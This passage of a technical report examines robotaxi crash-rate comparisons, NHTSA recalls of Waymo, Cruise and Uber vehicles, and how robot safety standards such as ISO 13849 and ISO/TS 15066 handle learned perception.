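NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

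The last step is to weight the human crash rate by location. Waymo added this step to its published figures in January 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 60% of its driving downtown, the human rate for the same mix of places is 4.4, so comparing the fleet with 2.8 would make it look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

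Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because states publish mileage as annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, so the benchmark will be too low if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so Koopman's call for a comparison with careful drivers applies to the crash rates too. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

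Waymo designed this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution. But an earlier round of results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo also lists the federal report for each crash so that others can repeat the count.

### The Insurance Institute study

IIHS did its own count in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed minor crashes from the automated total rather than adding missing ones to the human total. It merged duplicates among the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that were off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming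 down on a car.

For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and counted both groups to avoid understating the cars' crash rate. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles in total.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
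|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The 95% interval for the total runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected for human drivers. Waymo's true crash rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

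Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, but the two results are less comparable than they look because they use different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate at about 1.3 per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use most. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which drivers they are compared with.

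Injury rates are also lower for cars with nobody in them, because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed. Teoh and colleagues report that 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes are down by 82% too, which suggests that empty cars explain only part of the difference in injury rates.

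### Other operators and the missing mileage

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage data. For example, they counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles. That would be 5 per million miles, worse than human drivers, if the vehicles had driven 2 million miles, but 1 per million, better than Waymo, if they had driven 10 million. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes the missing mileage data as a blind spot that stops researchers from comparing companies at all.

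US companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles their cars drive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". In a letter to NHTSA in April, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require monthly mileage for each location, keep one up-to-date record per crash, stop companies from redacting whole descriptions, and distinguish remote staff who advise a car from those who drive it. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, which should remove many trivial incidents, but it still doesn't require mileage.

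Tesla began taking safety monitors out of its robotaxis in January 2026 and occasionally announces how many miles they have driven unsupervised. The total reached 1 million miles by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) by the end of that month, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

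*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports up to the same date. That is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate in the IIHS study. But the human rate covers only crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of crashes across all companies were that serious. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate would be 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. The share may well be higher now that companies no longer have to report the most trivial incidents. Tesla's robotaxis could therefore be safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

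Three of the 24 crashes also reveal little about the software because, according to Motorhead, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and don't drive.

Such comparisons easily go wrong. An earlier estimate by Fortune (2026) put Tesla's robotaxis at 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, most of them with a monitor on board, and concluded that they crashed eight times as often as people. But its human figure, one crash per 500,000 miles, is close to the national rate for crashes, not crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashed vehicles lowers the ratio to about five, and leaving out of Tesla's count the kind of minor bumps that people don't report would lower it further. Tesla's own statistics for its driver-assistance system have a similar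 flaw, in the company's favour. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that Tesla had compared its crashes in which airbags deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a much broader category.

### Deaths and the rule of three

In July, Tesla's head of AI said the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts about nine driverless crashes from May to July, so the claim holds only if none of those crashes counts as notable.

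If crashes happen at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3,000 staged crossings in the example safety case came from the same rule. With no crashes in 380,000 miles, the upper limit would be 7.9 crashes per million miles. That is about twice the human rate for police-reported crashes, so even a perfect record over that distance wouldn't have shown that the cars were safer than people.

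Fatal crashes are much rarer, so comparing their rates takes far more driving. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. A fleet would have to drive three times that far, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The Waymo cars in the study had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but cars with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

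Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument famous in 2016 in *Driving to Safety*. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and they calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have needed about 12.5 years. They concluded that developers couldn't prove a car was safe by test driving alone before they released it.

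Waymo's taxis have now driven almost that far while carrying the public, but the RAND figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo reports three crashes in a category that combines deaths with serious injuries, so up to three may have been fatal. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The next table shows what each possible number of fatal Waymo crashes would imply.

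| Fatal crashes among the three | Best estimate, compared with humans | 95% upper limit, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 79% |
| 2 | 33% | 105% |
| 3 | 50% | 130% |

If there was at most one fatal crash, Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate with 95% confidence. With two or three, it is probably still lower, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers whole urban areas up to 2024 and doesn't include Atlanta. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

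Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to rule out that they kill people as often as human drivers do, but indirect evidence makes this unlikely. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The drop in serious injuries also suggests fewer deaths, since whatever prevents serious crashes usually prevents fatal ones too.

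These totals also pool every version of the software since 2020. A new version might introduce a rare and deadly mistake that wouldn't show up in the miles driven by earlier versions. If one version drove 30 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one fatal crash per 10 million miles, or 4.5 times the human rate. Waymo argues that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research and that recent miles dominate the total. Pooling is fair for measuring the fleet's past effect on road safety, but the company has to rely on its safety case to approve the next version.

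### What the rates are evidence for

Waymo's crash rates measure the safety of a whole taxi operation. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also owns and maintains the fleet, fits each car with cameras, radar and lidar, and employs remote staff. The software keeps to speed limits, and there is no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Any of these factors could lower the crash rate even if the learned perception were mediocre.

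The rate can't separate their effects. To a first approximation, the harm that perception errors cause per mile is

(risky encounters per mile) × (share that perception gets wrong) × (share of those errors that nothing else corrects).

Suppose perception gets 1 risky encounter in 1,000 wrong and the backups fail to correct 1 error in 100. Harm would then occur in 1 risky encounter in 100,000. The rate would be the same if perception were ten times better and the backups ten times worse. A robot maker who copied only the perception would need to know which case fits Waymo, but couldn't learn this from the crash rate.

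Many of the crashes have little to do with the car's perception. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Somebody else was mainly responsible for the other 54, although a car that anticipated trouble better might have avoided a few of them.

Crash rates also leave out perception errors that don't cause crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points out that the IIHS study doesn't count cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. A car that passes a stopped school bus has misread the scene or failed to act on it, but the crash rate doesn't change unless the car hits a child.

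Supporters of the precedent reasonably reply that they propose household robots that combine learned perception with maps, several kinds of sensor, remote staff and monitoring by the company, rather than a neural network alone. Waymo's crash rates measure that combination, and they refute the claim that a machine can't be safe if learned perception sets its speed. But this reply covers only robots with comparable support. A family that buys a robot with two cameras and maintains it themselves can't rely on Waymo's record, and neither can Tesla for its camera-only taxis.

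## How cars have misread scenes: crashes and recalls

Crash investigations and recall reports give better evidence than crash rates of what goes wrong when a car fails. Manufacturers must file a recall report with NHTSA when they find a safety defect in vehicles sold or used in the United States. They write these reports themselves, and give exact dates and vehicle counts but often little detail about causes. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout.

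The failures fall into four groups. The software may fail to recognise an object or keep changing its label, give too little weight to a danger it has detected, misread a signal from another road user, or misjudge what has just happened in a collision.

### Missed objects and changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but was looking at a phone.

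The NTSB's 2019 crash report reconstructs how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
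| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to track her, and started again as if she were a new object. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than the width of two lanes, so even a rough track would have shown her heading into the car's path.

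The car had plenty of room to stop. It was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected her about 110 metres away. It needed 42 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as earlier (0.5 seconds and 6 m/s²).

When the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited another second before slowing down. Uber had programmed this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 6 m/s² without the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph and the impact energy by about two thirds. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, which left the operator as the only backup. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when the object's label changed.

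Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, also involved a moving object that the software misread. Two months earlier in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. According to the company, its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks pointed in different directions.

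In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had described some of the objects as clearly visible, so although lidar can miss thin objects such as chains, that can't explain every collision.

### Detected dangers with too little weight

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to Waymo's report on the resulting recall, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", which suggests that it had detected something there but underestimated the harm from hitting it.

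The same kind of mistake may explain why an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then drove on at a lower speed. It recalled 3,791 cars because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane.

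Waymo left the space for a cause blank, but a simple calculation shows how software can detect a danger and still drive into it. Planning software often assigns a penalty to each option and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that the water is too deep, and sets the penalty for driving into deep water at 50. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 10. If stopping on a fast road has a penalty of 12, because another vehicle might hit the car from behind, the car drives on. If the penalty for deep water were 100, driving on would have an expected penalty of 20 and the car would stop. The 20% estimate could be reasonable in both cases.

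It can be hard to tell whether a car failed to recognise a hazard or gave priority to avoiding a different one. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these seven cars gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

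The "and/or" matters because the two problems need different remedies. Engineers can train the software on more examples of closures if it doesn't recognise them, but that won't help much if it recognises a closure and treats a fast car behind as the greater danger.

Some of these cars had passengers. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* features a Bay Area couple who said their car sped through a construction zone with police following.

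### Misread signals from people

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report that one of its cars had not stayed stopped for such a bus. The car had come from a side street and passed in front of the bus.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its engineers had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The design did not cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off while the red lights were still flashing.

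Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Police issued 12 citations before the company finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November. There were no collisions.

Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents followed, and the NTSB is investigating several in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and another two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

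NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. That is worrying, but it doesn't prove the update failed. Cars had the faulty software for about two months and the corrected software for nearly a year, so even a much lower incident rate could have produced more incidents after the update. Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause.

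Another recall, in November 2026, concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer and a collision followed. The article doesn't mention whether anybody was hurt. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

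An officer's raised hand is harder for a car to handle than a red light because the order to stop remains in force after the gesture ends. If a passing lorry blocks the cameras' view of the officer, the car must still wait. Software that responded only to what it currently detected might follow a green light instead.

In the same month, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the police during a "traffic break". Highway patrol cars create a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back from debris or a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. But the people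 clearing the road rely on it being empty, so a car that gets past the patrol endangers them even if it can brake for them.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In the most serious robotaxi crash of this kind, the software misread a collision that had already happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

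Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, and that it was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software didn't identify them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

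Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it made the injuries worse. Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay put after any contact until a person checked the scene. This rule wouldn't have required the software to classify the impact correctly, but it would have left cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars for an update in November. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving the 271 million miles that Waymo has now driven would have between 3 and 27 such collisions. A developer could easily drive several million miles before release without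 discovering the problem. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo knew for months that its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes, but it didn't solve the problem. After the April events in Phoenix, it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again when seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May.

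Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. It told NHTSA that the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Most of these measures still relied on perception. The new slowdown feature, for example, worked only if the car detected a possible construction zone.

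The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more entered closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo made another update, which it described as reducing the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also described three cars entering a closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that event to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the recall report's date of 9 November.

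The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing both the closed lanes and the traffic break. KQED reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every area where it had offered freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

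On 19 November, Waymo filed its second closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 cars. It reported no related collisions or injuries. Rivers wrote on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and the cars were staying off freeways for now.

This case is awkward for defenders of the ISO 21448 process, because Waymo already knew that closed lanes were a hazard. By June, it had restricted its cars, changed the software and decided that freeway driving could resume. The restrictions worked while they lasted, but the company overestimated how well the new software would perform. Its cars entered closed lanes at least 13 times in the spring and 11 times in the autumn, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update reduced the rate, because the company hasn't published how far its cars drove on freeways in each period.

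### Meaning, shared errors and injuries

Waymo's five most recent recalls all involve, at least in part, mistakes about what something means or how much priority it deserves. Extra lidar would do little to prevent these mistakes.

These mistakes may outnumber missed objects by less than the recalls suggest. When a car passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone, police notice, cameras record it and people complain, while a near miss with an undetected cyclist may leave no record. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility, described earlier, show that undetected objects remain a serious problem for some systems.

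In several cases, Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where its cars could drive. It introduced weather restrictions and map changes on the day of the San Antonio flood, and NHTSA noted three weeks later that the permanent remedy was still under development. Engineers can close a road to the fleet quickly and without understanding the fault, but they need to know where the danger is likely to arise. Weather forecasts help with floods, and public agencies can announce construction in advance, but an officer may start directing traffic anywhere. A company may also refuse a restriction it considers unnecessary, as in the school-bus case.

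Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors can cluster in one place. Suppose 100 human drivers pass a confusing lane closure and each has an independent 1% chance of entering it. On average one does, and the chance that seven or more do is below 1 in 10,000. A fleet that misreads 1% of closures makes as many mistakes on average, but nearly every car may drive into a closure that the software misreads. The road crew there could face a series of cars in one night. The seven entries on 18 May are consistent with this, as are the two collisions with the same pickup in Phoenix.

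A company can also correct its whole fleet much faster than a government can retrain human drivers. Waymo distributed the school-bus update in 12 days and the June construction update in 13. Finding the problem and preparing a correction took longer, and 56 days passed between the first known school-bus event and the last car's update. Any mistake in the new version would have reached the whole fleet as quickly as the correction did.

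Most of these events hurt nobody.

| Failure | Known events | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | 1 collision | 1 death |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 collision | 1 serious injury |
| Waymo: towed pickup, 2023 | 2 collisions | None |
| Waymo: utility pole, 2024 | 1 collision | None |
| Waymo: gates and chains, 2022–2024 | 16 collisions | None |
| Waymo: school buses, September–November 2025 | 12 citations | None |
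| Waymo: flooded road, April 2026 | 1 entry | None |
| Waymo: construction zones, April–May 2026 | At least 13 entries | None reported |
| Waymo: manual traffic control, 2026 | 1 collision | Not stated |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | 11 entries | None |

The table covers only Uber, Cruise and Waymo's recalls. It leaves out the Santa Monica collision, which injured a child slightly but hasn't led to a recall.

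Waymo's record may partly reflect good backups. The company told NHTSA that its cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions while passing school buses, so a child stepping out would not necessarily have been hurt. Waymo may also have been lucky, because a car can enter a closed lane when no workers are nearby.

The two closed-lane recalls describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes, with no reported injuries. If the entries were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the chance of injury per entry. But seven happened on one day and five on another, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent events would. This record does not prove that the next car to enter a closed lane would avoid the road crew.

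## What robot safety standards allow learned perception to do

Self-driving cars rely on learned perception to protect people, and neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets a failure rate for it. Robot makers follow an older approach that does set failure rates, but mainly for simpler devices such as laser scanners, pressure mats and speed monitors. In a factory, a neural network can plan an arm's movements fairly freely as long as these devices stop the arm from hurting anyone. A robot is much harder to certify if the network itself has to protect people.

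### Performance levels under ISO 13849

A safety function is a task that a machine's controls must perform to protect people, such as slowing an arm when somebody comes near. ISO 13849, the main standard for these controls, grades their reliability from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to e. The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. An arm that could break a bone often needs PL d.

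At PL d, the rate of dangerous failures is between one per ten million hours and one per million hours. A failure is dangerous if the safety function would not work when somebody needed it, so it causes an injury only if a person gets in the way before the fault is detected.

The rate covers the whole chain from sensor to motor. Suppose that in 10 million hours, a laser scanner fails dangerously 0.8 times on average, the controller that reads it fails 0.1 times, and the drive that limits the arm's speed fails 2 times. The total is 2.9 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, which is within PL d. One robot would run for centuries on average before its first dangerous failure, but 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would have eight or nine a year in total. ISO 13849 also sets design requirements, such as self-checks and disciplined software development.

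The failure rate doesn't include cases where a sensor works as designed but still misses somebody. Suppose a learned detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the robot encounters people ten times an hour. Even if the camera, computer and power switch all meet PL d, the robot will miss somebody about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit PL d sets for failures. Misses would stay within that limit only if the detector missed at most 1 person in 10 million. By the rule of three, its developers would need 30 million varied encounters without a miss to show this with 95% confidence.

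Makers of conventional safety sensors can use a test object to show that a sensor will detect people. Under IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensing equipment, a safety laser scanner must detect a test piece of a stated size even if its surface reflects only about 2% of the light. A scanner that detects a thin black cylinder will also detect almost any leg at the same distance. No single test object can show that a neural network will recognise people, because a network that finds every dummy in a laboratory may still miss a child under a blanket.

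### Keeping a distance or limiting the contact

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robot arms that share a workspace with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The specification offers two main ways to protect a worker near a moving arm.

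One is to keep the arm far enough away that it can stop before it touches anyone. The protective separation distance is

S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + S_b + C + Z_h + Z_r.

The table explains each term and gives an illustrative value for an arm moving at 1 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h·(t_r + t_s) | How far a person walks at speed v_h while the system reacts (t_r) and the arm stops (t_s) | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
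| v_r·t_r | How far the arm moves at speed v_r before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_b | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far somebody can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| Z_h | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| S | Total | 1.85 m |

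If anyone comes closer than S, the arm must slow down or stop. Slowing down reduces S, but not by much. At 0.25 m/s with the same braking, S is still 1.27 metres, mostly because of the allowance for reach. The arm would therefore stop if someone took a cup from the counter beside it.

The 1.6 m/s walking speed is a standard assumption about adults at work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the service robot standard, tells manufacturers to consider whether such figures suit children and elderly people. If a child runs towards the arm at 10 km/h, the speed used earlier for the child at the kerb, the distance rises from 1.85 to 2.32 metres.

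The formula needs only a geometric measurement, which a laser scanner can supply. But it has no term for the chance that the sensor misses the person altogether.

The other method lets the arm touch people but limits the force and pressure. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, when the arm presses or squeezes, and twice that for a brief blow. It also limits the pressure on the breastbone to 120 newtons per square centimetre in a squeeze. A hard edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres reaches that pressure at only 12 newtons.

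Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a mass on a spring:

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_arm + 1/m_body.

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_arm and m_body are the effective masses of the arm and the body part. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass could hit the chest at up to 0.84 m/s without exceeding the 280-newton limit for a blow.

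The force limit is fixed, but it comes from pain tests on adults. The specification also expects designers to prevent blows to the head, which is difficult if a toddler's head is at the height of the robot's hand.

### Learned detectors in safety functions

A learned detector can make a robot more cautious without performing a safety function. Suppose a safety-rated scanner slows an arm to 0.25 m/s whenever anything comes within 2 metres, and a network slows it earlier if it recognises a child. If the network misses the child, the scanner's limit still applies. The network performs a safety function if it can lift that limit, for example by keeping the arm at full speed when it classifies the nearby object as a chair. If it mistakes a crawling child for a chair, nothing else slows the arm.

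In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The certification company Nemko Digital notes that the report offers guidance and has no mandatory requirements.

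The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to show that the technology has the necessary properties, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A deep network that recognises people can hardly belong in Class I, because engineers can't review millions of learned weights as they would review ordinary code. Its developers would have to argue that their additional methods are good enough for Class II.

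A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for Part 1, lists the same three uses and says engineers should apply the document with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS.

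IEC TS 62998-1, from 2019, deals more directly with the gap in ISO 13849. It covers sensors that protect people, including new types that have no product standard. Manufacturers must specify what the sensor can detect and show that it works dependably in the intended conditions, such as dust or changing light. A learned detector could qualify in principle, but its maker would have to produce convincing evidence for every kind of home where the robot might work.

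Many engineers would rather keep AI out of safety functions altogether, as EHS Today's opinion article *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) recommends. This rule is sensible where a scanner can prevent the harm, as it often can in a warehouse, but it is less helpful for a robot carrying a hot pan, where a scanner may not prevent a burn.

No company appears to have announced a product in 2025 or 2026 with a certified safety function that depends on learned person detection. A newly certified sensor from Sonair comes closest. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) presents it as a reason to reassess how robots perceive their surroundings when they share space with people. *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (Automation World, 2026) reports the company's claim that it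 is the first of its kind. The sensor locates objects in three dimensions from ultrasonic echoes, so it could help a robot detect somebody leaning over a table, whom a scanner near the floor would miss. Because it locates objects without identifying them, its certification sets no precedent for trusting a neural network to distinguish a child from a chair.

### Standards for robots in homes

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do chores. It includes wrong decisions by a robot among the possible causes of harm. Manufacturers can make the decisions more reliable or limit the damage a wrong one can do. A designer using learned perception has roughly the same two options.

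The 2024 draft of the revision extends the standard to service robots at home and at work. It excludes toys, cleaning robots, lawn mowers and anything faster than 20 km/h. A clause list from iTeh Standards shows separate requirements for sensing objects, sensing the floor, speed, force and autonomous decisions. The draft defines a hazardous floor as one on which a robot could slip or roll over and hurt somebody, which would include a wet kitchen floor.

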